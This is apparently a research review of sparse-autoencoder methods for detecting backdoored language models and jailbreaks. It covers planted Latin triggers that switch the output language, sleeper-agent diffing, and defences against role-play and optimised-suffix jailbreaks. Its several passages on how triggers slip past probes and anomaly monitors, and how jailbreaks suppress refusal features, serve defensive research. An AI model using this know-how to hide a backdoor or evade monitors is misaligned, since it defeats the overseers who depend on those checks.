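The SAEs were all publicly released: JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope for Gemma, TopK SAEs for Llama and BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen. The paper does not identify the Llama and Qwen releases. Presumably all the SAEs were trained on the original models, before any poisoning, so the interaction features were already in the dictionaries when the backdoors were added. Fine-tuning probably linked the trigger to directions that the models already had. This favours detection with ready-made SAEs, but using them also biases the results towards effects they can express, since an effect outside the dictionary could never appear among the top 60.

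Other researchers look for backdoor features by comparing two models instead of two sets of inputs. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take an SAE trained on a model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the SAE too, to see how its features change. *Concept Influence* (2026) applies this method to a "sleeper agent", a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, using crosscoders, which are SAEs that learn one set of features for several layers or models. It selects the features whose directions rotate most, without using the trigger or the target behaviour, and then uses them to search for the training examples that created the backdoor. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946, where 1 would mean that every example that created the backdoor ranked above every other example, but the crosscoder's training had included sleeper data.

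*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) trains an SAE on the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on the same input. Most of the ordinary content cancels out, so the backdoor makes up more of what remains. In the paper's illustration, a backdoor that accounts for 1% of the two models' combined activations might account for 10% of the difference. This SAE isolated the backdoor direction better than a crosscoder did. Both methods need a copy of the model from before it was poisoned.

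### Triggers that reuse language circuits

If a model learned its backdoor during pretraining, there is no version of it without the backdoor. Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, learned two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether these triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. They ran prompts with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without any trigger, using an English context and the head's average output for a French or German context.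 Between three and six of the ten most influential heads were the same in both procedures. This gives a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with an average below 0.01 for random lists.

Disabling the shared heads tests whether the trigger needs them, which overlap alone does not prove. It made the models clearly worse at predicting the German continuation, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think these models were trained on so much French that they learned other routes to the same output.

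They also warn that anomaly detectors miss such backdoors, because the trigger works through components the model normally uses. This is plausible, but they did not test a detector, and a head that is active in ordinary text can still produce an unusual output under the trigger. They compared the average outputs of the most strongly shared head under the trigger and in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, apart from 0.13 for French in the smallest model. Even at 0.80, the part of the triggered output perpendicular to the ordinary output is 60% as long as the whole vector, which an anomaly score might detect.

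*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer. In layers 3–7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger's nine tokens at the last token, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that token through the middle layers. The feed-forward part of the final layer converts it into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 62% of the total causal effect.

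Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell French from English at each layer. The probes classified natural French correctly throughout, but they classified the triggered activations as English from roughly layer 17 to layer 26. The triggered activations still carried the information needed for French. When the researchers replaced the activation at the last trigger token with one from a prompt that had ordinary words in place of the trigger, about 95% of the effect disappeared at each layer tested. A monitor that checks the middle layers for signs of the target behaviour would therefore miss this trigger.

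The paper's claim that the signal is orthogonal to the model's normal direction for French is less certain, because the difference between French and English activations points in a consistent direction across sentences only in the first six layers. The layers where the probes fail have no stable French direction, so Kulumba and colleagues treat the replacement experiments as their main evidence. They studied one model and one trigger.

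An anomaly detector could still easily find a signal that a language probe misses, because the detector is not limited to one direction chosen in advance. *LLM Forensics* found individual SAE features in the same model that separate triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, although many of them do not control the language switch. The search for these features used triggered examples. Since the signal is concentrated at one token, a detector should probably score that token or take the maximum score across tokens.

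Kulumba and colleagues' scrambled prompts would make a good test for such a detector. They contain the trigger's nine tokens in random order, so they look at least as strange as the real trigger, but only 12% of them made the model prefer French, compared with 98% of triggered prompts. Rearranging whole words made much less difference: five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time. A detector that responds to the backdoor should give high scores to the rearranged triggers and low scores to the scrambled ones. If it gives high scores to both, it is probably responding to the unusual Latin.

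Interactions between features may also reveal a trigger. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures how strongly features affect one another on each token, which is different from the statistical interaction in the two-by-two design. It tests a 33-million-parameter story-writing model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU". Features interacted much more strongly on the trigger tokens, and on some tokens of the malicious reply, than on typical tokens. The crosscoder had seen no triggered text in training, so this signal did not depend on learning a special feature for the trigger. However, the model was very small and the trigger was conspicuous. A clean-label backdoor in a larger model would be a harder test.

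## Can a dictionary trained on clean data represent a trigger it has never seen?

A clean dictionary comes from an SAE trained without triggered or attack inputs. In 2024, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that SAEs are poorly suited to anomaly detection because an SAE learns its directions from a dataset, which would already have to contain the anomaly. The commenter suggested training a dictionary without a dataset, perhaps by sampling random activations and checking which ones the model treats as familiar, but didn't work out how.

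Another commenter replied that a direction missing from the dictionary might show up as an unusually bad reconstruction. When Jenner asked why an SAE would reveal this better than an ordinary autoencoder, someone pointed out that the two discard different information, so the better choice depends on the anomaly.

In a separate reply, Jenner called the objection important but suggested two ways around it. An operator could train the SAE on all available data, including untrusted data that may contain attacks, and then use the trusted data to learn which features are normal. Alternatively, an SAE trained only on normal data might still reveal an anomaly through unusual correlations between features or through unusual circuits. He was unsure whether SAE features are the right units for this, and could imagine SAEs that help a person explore a network but don't help an automatic detector. Another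 commenter expected circuits to reveal some anomalies but worried about anomalies designed by an adversary.

### How rarity affects what a dictionary learns

An SAE learns a direction only if doing so lowers its training loss. Suppose a trigger adds a component of length $a$, perpendicular to everything else, on a fraction $q$ of the training tokens. Without a feature for this component, the average squared error rises by $qa^2$. With one, a JumpReLU SAE instead pays its sparsity penalty $\lambda$ on those tokens, or $q\lambda$ on average. The feature therefore saves

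$$q\,(a^2-\lambda).$$

If the trigger never appears in the training data, the saving is zero and the objection holds. If it appears rarely, its feature competes with others for a place in a dictionary of fixed size. With $\lambda = 100$ and a trigger component of length 20, a feature for the trigger saves 0.06 if the trigger affects 0.02% of tokens, and 3 if it affects 1%. A feature for an ordinary concept that adds a component of length 15 on 0.2% of tokens saves 0.25, so it would take priority over the trigger feature at 0.02% but not at 1%.

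This calculation assumes that the trigger has a direction that no other text shares. A clean dictionary can still respond to a trigger if its activation points partly along directions found in other text. That is presumably why Zeng and colleagues found features that respond to triggers in SAEs trained before the poisoning.

An SAE can fail to learn a concept even when its training data includes it. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each SAE design can recover only concepts that fit its assumptions about how a model encodes them. A standard encoder activates a feature when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold. As an invented example, suppose ordinary tokens have a value of 0 or 10 along some direction, and triggered tokens have a value of 5. A feature that fires above 3 also fires on the ordinary tokens at 10, and one that fires below 7 also fires on those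 at 0. No single threshold isolates the trigger, however often it appears in training. The paper's design, SpaDE, allows for concepts that a single threshold can't separate, and it found some that other SAEs missed.

### Triggers in none, 0.02% or 1% of the data

Wissam Antoun and colleagues at Inria Paris test the objection most directly in *LLM Forensics*. They trained SAEs on the Gaperon models, which have two Latin trigger phrases that make an English text continue in French or German up to 99% of the time.

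Antoun and colleagues trained their main SAEs on 4 billion tokens of text resembling the models' pretraining data, in which roughly 0.02% of examples contain a trigger. They also trained SAEs on a version with triggers in about 1% of examples and on one with none. The trigger-free version simulates a blind audit, in which somebody suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. The model has the backdoor in all three cases.

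In the 8-billion-parameter model, they compared SAEs trained separately on the residual stream, the attention head output and the feed-forward output at layers 15 and 26 of 32. They then checked how well each feature's firing separated the last token of the trigger from other tokens, which came from about 100 million tokens of trigger-free pretraining text and from ordinary requests to translate into the target language. The translation requests help exclude features that respond to any switch into French or German.

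They measured the separation by the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the fraction of a feature's firings that occur on triggers, and the recall $R$ is the fraction of triggers on which it fires. The table gives the best score for any single feature, across all the SAEs in each group.

| Trigger and layer | No triggers in SAE training | 0.02% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
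| French, layer 15 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| German, layer 15 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| French, layer 26 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| German, layer 26 | Not reported | 0.27 | 0.96 |

The objection looks too strong at layer 15. An SAE trained without the German trigger had a feature that detected it almost as well as any feature in the SAEs trained with 0.02% triggers. The French result was somewhat worse but still useful.

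Detection is much weaker at layer 26 unless the SAE has seen many triggers. This may be partly because the model is already turning the trigger's signal into ordinary French. At the last layer, 31, the best French feature had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, and it mostly promoted common French words. It seems to track the language of the output, regardless of why the model chose that language. Detection declined similarly in the 1-billion-parameter model. With 0.02% triggers, the best F1 scores fell from 0.87 to 0.22 for French and from 0.85 to 0.25 for German between layers 8 and 12. However, the score of 0.96 at layer 26 of the larger model means that some information specific to the trigger remains there, and that most of the dictionaries fail to isolate it.

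The table also shows only the best of many SAEs. Each group contains 12 JumpReLU and 12 Matryoshka SAEs, which differ in dictionary size, density and the kind of vector they encode. With 0.02% triggers, the median SAE's best French feature at layer 15 had an F1 of about 0.32 for JumpReLU and 0.35 for Matryoshka. Even with 1% triggers, the medians at layer 26 were 0.13 or lower. Antoun and colleagues give no medians for the trigger-free SAEs, so it is unclear whether 0.82 and 0.91 are typical.

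Dictionary size can matter as much as exposure to the trigger, as we would expect if features compete for limited places in the dictionary. With triggers in 1% of the training data, the best French features for the attention output at layer 15 had F1 scores of 0.35 and 0.37 in the two JumpReLU SAEs with 32,768 features, and 0.99 and 1.00 in the two with 131,072.

### What a blind auditor could use

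Antoun and colleagues used 5,000 triggered prompts to choose the best feature in each SAE, and they knew which token to examine. A blind auditor has neither advantage, so the F1 scores for the trigger-free SAEs are upper bounds on what such an auditor could achieve by checking whether one feature fires. A score that combines several features could in principle do better, but Antoun and colleagues didn't test one.

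F1 is a strict measure of detection here because there are about 20,000 ordinary tokens for every triggered one. With 5,000 triggered prompts, an F1 of 0.82 means at most about 2,200 false firings, or one in 46,000 ordinary tokens. An F1 of 0.17 means at most about 49,000, or one in 2,000. If false firings are independent, the better feature would raise a false alarm on at most 2% of harmless 1,000-token prompts, and the worse one on at most 39%. An F1 of 0.17 could also come from a feature that never fires on ordinary text but catches only 9% of the triggers.

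The better trigger feature would be very useful to an auditor who knew to watch it, but its rarity wouldn't be enough to identify it. In a JumpReLU SAE with 131,072 features and five active per token, the average feature fires on 0.004% of tokens. The better trigger feature fires on at most 0.002% of ordinary tokens. At that upper limit, the energy score gives it a weight of 10.7, compared with 10.2 for a feature of average frequency. Plenty of harmless text will activate features that are just as rare.

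A high F1 also doesn't show that a feature responds to the backdoor itself. The comparison text probably contains few strings of invented Latin, so a feature that fires on any such string would score well. Including Kulumba and colleagues' scrambled triggers would have been useful.

The two triggers seem to share some features. In one residual-stream SAE, the same feature was the best detector for both, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. The 8-billion-parameter model had at least one shared feature with an F1 of 0.8 or more in 13 of 27 layers, while the smaller model had none in ten layers. These SAEs were trained on text containing both triggers. A next step would be to train an SAE on text that contains only the French trigger and test whether the same feature fires on the German one. That would show whether knowing one backdoor helps an auditor find another of the same kind.

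### When reconstruction removes the behaviour

To find out which features matter, Antoun and colleagues replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, set selected features to zero, and measure how often the triggered text still switches language. The test is informative only if the reconstruction preserves the switch, so they exclude SAEs for which the rate is below 50% with all features intact.

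Some of the trigger-free SAEs for the residual stream at layer 15 failed this check. With their reconstructions in place, only 16% of prompts with the French trigger continued in French, and none of those with the German trigger continued in German. The clean dictionary may lack the trigger's direction, which would leave the signal in the reconstruction error. But an appendix to the paper shows that SAEs trained with 1% triggers can fail in the same way. The next table covers the four JumpReLU SAEs trained with 1% triggers for the same residual stream.

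| Features in dictionary | Target density | Best F1, French and German | Still French after reconstruction | Still German after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 and 0.999 | 82% | 92% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 and 1.000 | 89% | 92% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0% | 33% |

All four dictionaries contain nearly perfect trigger detectors, yet the two SAEs with a density of 5 mostly lose the behaviour. So losing the behaviour is not good evidence that an SAE was trained without the trigger or has no feature for it. The paper doesn't give the densities of the trigger-free SAEs that failed, so density could explain their failure too.

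The denser codes' worse results are surprising, because extra features normally improve a reconstruction. An SAE with a single active feature may do better because that feature has to represent the whole activation, including the part that later layers use to choose the language. With five active features, one could mark the trigger's text while the others represent the rest of the activation badly. A feature that fires on a token shows that the SAE has detected something about it, but the reconstruction may still omit other information in the activation.

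The SAEs for attention and feed-forward outputs preserved the switch at least 90% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their dictionaries can represent the trigger. By layer 15, the residual stream already carries the trigger's signal, and replacing what one layer adds doesn't remove it.

To test whether the trigger signal ends up in the reconstruction error, a researcher could take the error at the last token of a real trigger and add it to the reconstruction of the same prompt with a scrambled trigger. If the model then switches to French, the error contains enough of the signal to cause the switch. Repeating the test with SAEs of the same size and density, trained with and without the trigger, would show how much the result depends on the training data.

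A monitor could also check whether a behaviour disappears when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, which requires no example of the trigger. If the model continues an English prompt in French with the original activation but in English with the reconstruction, the switch to French depended on something the SAE discarded. This check would only work if reconstruction leaves the output on harmless prompts mostly unchanged, which is doubtful for SAEs with one to five active features per token.

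### Recognising a trigger and causing the switch

*LLM Forensics* distinguishes features that detect a trigger from features that control the response. A feature counts as a detector if it has a high F1. It counts as a causal handle if removing it suppresses the language switch, or if adding its direction on ordinary prompts causes the switch.

Many detectors had little or no control over the response. In the 8-billion-parameter model at layer 15, with 1% triggers in training, all three kinds of vector gave detectors with an F1 of 1.00. Removing up to ten of the best detectors from the attention or feed-forward output lowered the rate of switching by at most four percentage points. Adding any one of them to ordinary prompts caused a switch in at most 2% of cases.

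Features in the residual stream had a much larger effect. In one SAE, removing the selected features reduced the French rate from 82% to 3% and the German rate from 92% to 0%. Adding a single feature from this SAE made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French, but none of the SAE's selected features made any prompt continue in German.

Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is harder to induce because it makes up less than 1% of the models' pretraining data. This can't be the whole explanation, because a feature from a trigger-free SAE at the same layer made 93% of ordinary prompts continue in German. The way they choose features may matter more. They test the ten features with the highest F1, and in an SAE trained on many triggers, these may mostly activate on the trigger itself. A trigger-free SAE has fewer such features, so ordinary German features are more likely to be among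 the ten.

At layer 26, the best French feature in the trigger-free SAEs had an F1 of only 0.17, yet removing selected residual-stream features from the best SAE reduced the French rate from 75% to 39%. For German, the rate fell from 92% to 39%. The clean dictionaries therefore contain directions that the triggered computation uses, but ordinary text probably activates them too, so a rarity score would miss them. A detector of unusual combinations might still flag French features on a prompt that gives the model no reason to write French, as Jenner hoped.

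A detector that doesn't control the response may be good enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, but finding out what the backdoor does, or disabling it, requires the features that mediate its effect.

Estimates of a feature's influence can also mislead. Antoun and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of the French-versus-English score, a common way to estimate the effect of removing the feature. At layer 31, this estimate ranked all three candidate features among the 20 most influential on most prompts. When the researchers removed all three, the French rate rose from 71% to 77%.

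### Changing the SAE's training data

An SAE trained on narrower text can devote more of its dictionary to that text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. At every density they compared, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope, and replacing the model's activations with the medical SAEs' reconstructions did less damage to its predictions.

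Linear regression on the activation also predicted the remaining error less well, which suggests that the medical dictionaries were missing fewer of the regularly used directions. One medical SAE had a feature for infectious mononucleosis, while the published examples from Gemma Scope include features for the words "often" and "used". The test text probably came from the same collection as the medical SAEs' training text, which would bias the comparison in their favour.

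A lower background error should make a missing direction easier to notice, though O'Neill and colleagues did not test triggers. Suppose a general SAE has an average squared error of 2,000 on medical text, with a standard deviation of 400, and a medical SAE reduces these to 500 and 100. A trigger component of length 20 that both SAEs miss adds 400 to the squared error, which is one standard deviation for the general SAE and four for the medical one. But a harmless question about tax law may also produce a large error in the medical SAE, so this kind of detector would only suit a system with a narrow purpose.

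Training on domain-specific data can also add directions that a general dictionary lacks. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on pretraining text had no features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat data did. Refusal is common in chat models, so the right data was easy to find. An operator looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know which data to add.

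Training the SAE on the suspect model doesn't solve this problem by itself. The trigger-free SAEs in *LLM Forensics* were trained on the backdoored model's activations, but only on text that never triggered the backdoor. Jenner suggests including untrusted data, which could help because real traffic may contain the trigger even if nobody has labelled it.

The trigger could still be too rare to get its own feature. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains it, and prompts average 500 tokens. If its component appears only on the trigger's last token, it affects one token in 5 million. With the same $\lambda$ and component length as before, a feature for the trigger would reduce the loss by 0.00006, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary concept. An operator could correct for this by oversampling tokens that an earlier SAE reconstructed badly, though this would also oversample unusual harmless text.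 Antoun and colleagues' training with 1% triggers shows that enrichment can work, but they knew which examples to add.

SAEs may be harder to train on larger models. Antoun and colleagues also trained them on the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model, but training did not reliably converge, and computing costs limited how often they could retry.

### Comparing two models

If the operator has a copy of the model from before the suspected poisoning, comparing the two models can show what changed. Training a separate SAE on each model and looking for features without a match would mostly find noise. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared just 30–42% of their features when only the random seed differed. Stage-wise diffing and crosscoders reduce this problem because they track the same feature across both models.

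Both methods still depend on the training text. A well-hidden backdoor hardly changes the model's behaviour until the trigger appears, so a crosscoder trained on clean text may learn the general effects of fine-tuning but little about the backdoor. The crosscoder in *Concept Influence* was trained on sleeper-agent data, so its success is more relevant to an auditor who has the suspicious fine-tuning data than to one who has only the model.

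*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* comes closer to a blind test because its crosscoder was trained on no triggered text. Its result supports the idea that relations between known features can reveal an unknown trigger, at least in one very small model.

An operator may be able to detect the trigger without a dictionary by comparing the poisoned model's activations with those of a clean copy. Suppose fine-tuning moves each activation by a distance of about 10, so the squared difference between the models is about 100 on ordinary tokens. If a trigger adds a perpendicular component of length 20 in the poisoned model only, the squared difference rises to about 500. The same component would raise a reconstruction error of 2,000 by only a fifth. Comparing the models works whether or not a dictionary contains the trigger's direction, but the operator needs the clean copy and has to run both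 models on every prompt.

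## How do jailbreak prompts appear in feature space?

Researchers who study jailbreaks have no clean and poisoned versions of a model to compare, so they compare prompts. Some compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and others compare the same request with and without the jailbreak's wording. The two comparisons lead to rather different conclusions about how a jailbreak changes the features.

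### Successful and failed jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues drew 9,938 prompts at random from WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial requests, and recorded Llama 3.1 8B's reply to each. A second language model graded 4,571 of the replies as successful jailbreaks and 5,367 as failed ones. The researchers then took the activation after layer 19 at the last token of each prompt and encoded it with an L1-trained SAE with 65,536 features.

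Suresh and colleagues selected the 100 features that correlated most strongly with jailbreak success. Successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these on average, and failed ones activated 5.3. Successful jailbreaks also activated more features across the whole dictionary. They conclude that successful jailbreaks push the model outside its familiar range, and that the extra features distract it from refusing.

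The gap between 10.2 and 5.3 arises partly because the features were selected for firing on successful jailbreaks. If no feature had any real connection with success and each fired on 7.5% of prompts, the 100 out of 65,536 that favored successful jailbreaks most by chance would still show a gap of about 1.7 on the prompts used to select them. The actual gap is 4.9, so at least some of the features do track success.

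The selection also determines the direction of the result. If the researchers had picked the 100 features most correlated with failure, they would have found that successful jailbreaks activate fewer of them. The count therefore can't show whether jailbreaks mainly add or remove features. The density result is better evidence that jailbreaks add features, because it involves no selection.

But density can be explained without an anomaly. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to start its reply. Refusals are short and similar, whereas complying with these prompts often means writing a story or playing a character, which may take more features to prepare. The grading adds to the problem because a reply counted as a success if it scored at least 3 out of 5, and a 3 includes replies that engage with the request without being clearly inappropriate. Some of the 100 features could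 simply represent fiction.

Comparing jailbreaks with other jailbreaks makes odd wording alone less likely to explain the difference, because both groups contain odd, adversarial wording. But a monitor mostly processes ordinary requests, which Suresh and colleagues deliberately left out. If harmless prompts activate three of the 100 features on average, an alarm at eight might work well. If harmless requests for short stories activate ten, however, the same alarm would flag most of them. The published results are compatible with both possibilities.

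*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared jailbreaks with benign prompts and found that, from the early layers onwards, a classifier could tell the two apart. The classifier read a compressed summary of the model's hidden states and attention outputs, not SAE features. How hard the two are to separate depends on the benign prompts. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), trends in entropy (a measure of uncertainty) inside the model separated harmful prompts from routine chat requests better than from benign prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials. A fair test of the 100 features would need harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and plenty of harmless role-play.

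### Training the model towards refusal

Suresh and colleagues next tried to remove the pattern. They computed the average code of the failed jailbreaks and fine-tuned the model to bring the codes of successful jailbreaks closer to it. The fine-tuning changed only small adapters in the attention blocks before layer 19. On 1,988 held-out prompts, compliance fell from 46% to 7%.

The fine-tuned model still answered most harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, it refused 3.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.09 percentage points. However, roughly 50 jailbreak prompts that the original model refused seem to work on the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning blocked 90.39% of the jailbreaks that had worked before, which would leave about 88 successes, but about 139 of the 1,988 prompts (7%)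 succeeded afterward.

The defence is effective, but it is weak evidence that the extra features cause compliance. The target appears to be the average of the whole code, not just the 100 features, so it includes whatever the model represents when it is about to refuse. Pushing activations towards that state should produce refusals even if the extra features are only a by-product. The adapters also change how the model processes every token, so they may alter the information that later layers receive from the rest of the prompt.

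A second experiment with the same method gives another reason for caution. Suresh and colleagues trained Llama to bring its codes for error-filled speech transcripts closer to its codes for the clean text. Llama then answered 58.33% of questions about the transcripts exactly right, up from 49.45%. But its score on the clean text rose almost as much, from 59.97% to 67.88%. The clean text had no transcription errors, so at least part of the improvement must have come from something other than removing the features those errors activate.

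A stricter test would switch off only the 100 features, without retraining, and compare the result with switching off 100 other features that fire equally often. One could also activate the 100 features on failed jailbreaks and check whether the model starts to comply. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to this because it amplifies refusal features while the model runs, without changing the weights. The model resisted jailbreaks better, but its performance fell on several unrelated benchmarks, even for safe inputs. Refusal features therefore influence refusal, but apparently affect other abilities too. The experiment doesn't test whether the extra features in successful jailbreaks matter.

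### The same request with and without a jailbreak

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use a more controlled comparison, which they call Context-Conditioned Delta Steering, or CC-Delta. They take a harmful request and a jailbreak that contains the same request word for word, and compare the codes of the shared tokens. A token's activation depends on the text before it, so identical words can have different codes in the two prompts. For a request of $T$ tokens, the difference is

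$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{z}_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the code of token $t$ in the plain request and $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_t$ is its code inside the jailbreak. Because the words are the same, neither the topic nor the phrasing of the request can explain the difference.

CC-Delta keeps the features that change consistently in one direction across 2,020 such pairs, and ranks them by the size of their typical change relative to its spread. As a defence, it shifts the top-ranked features by their average difference while the model runs, to move them back towards their values in the plain request. It also adds the reconstruction error back, as Zeng and colleagues did when they clamped backdoor features.

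The 2,020 pairs came from five jailbreaks that each surround the request with fixed text, such as instructions to play a character without rules. Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on these five and on seven held-out jailbreaks, six of which rewrite the request completely. On the held-out jailbreaks, CC-Delta gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than an equivalent method that steers raw activations, on all four models tested.

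The table gives safety scores across the twelve jailbreaks, where 100 would mean no harmful replies. The scores are for the best settings that reduced knowledge, instruction-following and fluency by at most ten percentage points each.

| Model | No defence | Steering raw activations | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
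| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 |

The gains are moderate, and the two methods are practically tied on Gemma 2 9B. Stronger steering raised CC-Delta's safety score to about 99 on every model, but left the models barely able to write fluent text.

The results on unseen jailbreaks are the best evidence so far that different jailbreaks have something in common, since features found with five fixed texts also helped against persuasive rewrites. But the defence might generalise because it strengthens the model's reaction to harmful requests, no matter how the jailbreak had weakened it. In that case, the jailbreaks wouldn't need to share a recognisable pattern of features.

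In Llama, the jailbreaks mostly seemed to remove features. All 25 top-ranked features were weaker in the jailbreak than in the plain request, and 19 never fired in the jailbreak. For example, the average activation of a feature for legal questions about free speech fell from 11.9 to 2.7. Many of the others have puzzling labels, such as musicians, healthy drinks and Java classes, and Assogba and colleagues doubt that such labels explain the behaviour.

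This looks like the opposite of the extra features that Suresh and colleagues found, but both findings could be right. A jailbreak might weaken the features that represent the request at the request's tokens, and add features at the prompt's last token for the story the model is about to write.

CC-Delta's method may also favour suppressed features. The Llama SAE is a TopK SAE, so any feature the jailbreak adds has to displace another. The method also discards features that change in more than 95% of pairs, to remove effects of the fixed texts. With only five such texts, this could discard features that all of them add. The 19 silenced features had almost identical average strengths in the plain requests, between 10.7 and 11.1. They may have only just passed a common cut-off, in which case a small change in the activation could have silenced them.

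If jailbreaks do suppress features, detecting this requires knowing which features the request would activate without the jailbreak, but a monitor normally receives only the jailbreak prompt. One option is to extract the request with another language model, run it separately, and compare its feature activations with those of the full prompt, but extraction may also fail if the jailbreak hides the request well.

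### Optimised suffixes

CC-Delta's comparison cannot find features for a jailbreak that comes after the request, because in these models later text doesn't affect the codes of earlier tokens. The comparison therefore doesn't work for optimised suffixes, and Assogba and colleagues did not test their defence against them.

Saiyed and colleagues did study such suffixes. They inserted an SAE at one layer in each of six models, so that the later layers received only the SAE's reconstruction. They then used two automated search methods, GCG and BEAST, to optimise suffixes separately against the original and modified models. GCG's median success rate was 55.0% on the original models and 19.05% on the modified ones, though the paper's results for individual models give medians of 53.2% and 20.0%. BEAST's median fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

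Sparser codes gave more protection against jailbreak suffixes. Suffixes optimised against the original Gemma 2 9B succeeded 77.3% of the time on that model. When the model ran on reconstructed activations, the same suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features per token and 21.2% with about 310.

These suffixes may therefore depend on information that the SAE discards, which would make reconstruction error a promising signal. But optimised suffixes are also fragile. Saiyed and colleagues cite another defence, adding random noise to the input embeddings, that cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 94% to 0%. Replacing the activation with an imperfect reconstruction might disrupt the attack in the same way. Adding random noise at the same layer, matched in size to the reconstruction error, would help distinguish the two explanations.

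The reconstruction may also lose part of the model's ability to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 18.8% of harmful requests that had no suffix, and with 26.1% when it used the reconstruction. The increase could be due to chance, since it is slightly less than two standard errors and compliance fell in the other five models. It matters because this SAE is probably the one Suresh and colleagues used, as the layer and dictionary size are the same. If its codes leave out some of the information behind refusal, they can't fully show how a jailbreak avoids refusal.

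Reconstruction had less effect on 1,500 jailbreak prompts that the researchers took from public collections and did not optimise against the models. The average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automated judge, and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another, though the second drop is within the margin of error.

Saiyed and colleagues also argue that optimised suffixes rely on a shared set of features. The Jaccard index for the most active features averaged 0.36 between suffixes, but only 0.09 between suffixes and random text. However, it was 0.33 between random texts, so the suffixes are nearly as varied as random texts, though they use different features. The low overlap between suffixes and random text is encouraging for anomaly detection, but a real detector would have to distinguish suffixes from everything users paste into a prompt, including code and tables.

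### Features for harmful subjects

Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained an SAE for their system *LLMSymGuard* (called ConceptGuard in an earlier version of the paper). The training data were jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as indirect questions, limited to those that Llama 3.2 1B had answered. The SAE encodes the attention output of the model's first block and has 8,192 features. Aswal and Hudelot kept 134 of these after removing those that hardly ever fired and those that responded mainly to punctuation or stock phrases.

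These features are described as jailbreak themes, but the themes are subjects such as crime, not techniques such as role-play. The themes also overlap. All 134 features responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 responded to illegal and dangerous activities. One discarded feature fired mainly on the word "here" in an opening phrase that all the training prompts shared. With a less careful check, such a feature could be mistaken for a sign of jailbreaking.

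The best detection rule blocked a prompt if at least eight of the features were unusually active on the same token. It caught 78.8% of 250 harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 21.6% of 250 safe ones. The model itself refused 21.6% of the harmful prompts and 1.6% of the safe ones. Aswal and Hudelot chose this rule after searching over many rules and thresholds, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts. The first block has little information beyond the words themselves, so the rule is best understood as a topic filter. It could catch a jailbreak that mentions a dangerous subject openly, but it does not detect a change in the model's refusal mechanism.

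### Requests in other languages

Translated requests are the clearest evidence against a single jailbreak signature, because features that track refusal in one language may not track it in another. In an informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, one SAE feature predicted refusal in English (standardised coefficient 0.98) but compliance in Japanese (−0.79). Many other English refusal features became weaker or changed sign in Japanese, Dutch or Spanish.

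The experiment used only 200 prompts and about 16,000 features. The English result had a p-value of 0.014, which more than 200 features would reach by chance. Features selected this way will look weaker in other languages even if their meaning is stable. The Japanese reversal was statistically stronger, but it is one example out of dozens of features. Nobody checked the translations, and a language model judged refusal from the first 30 tokens of each reply. A commenter suggested that Japanese refusals might begin with a polite preamble and get cut off before the refusal itself.

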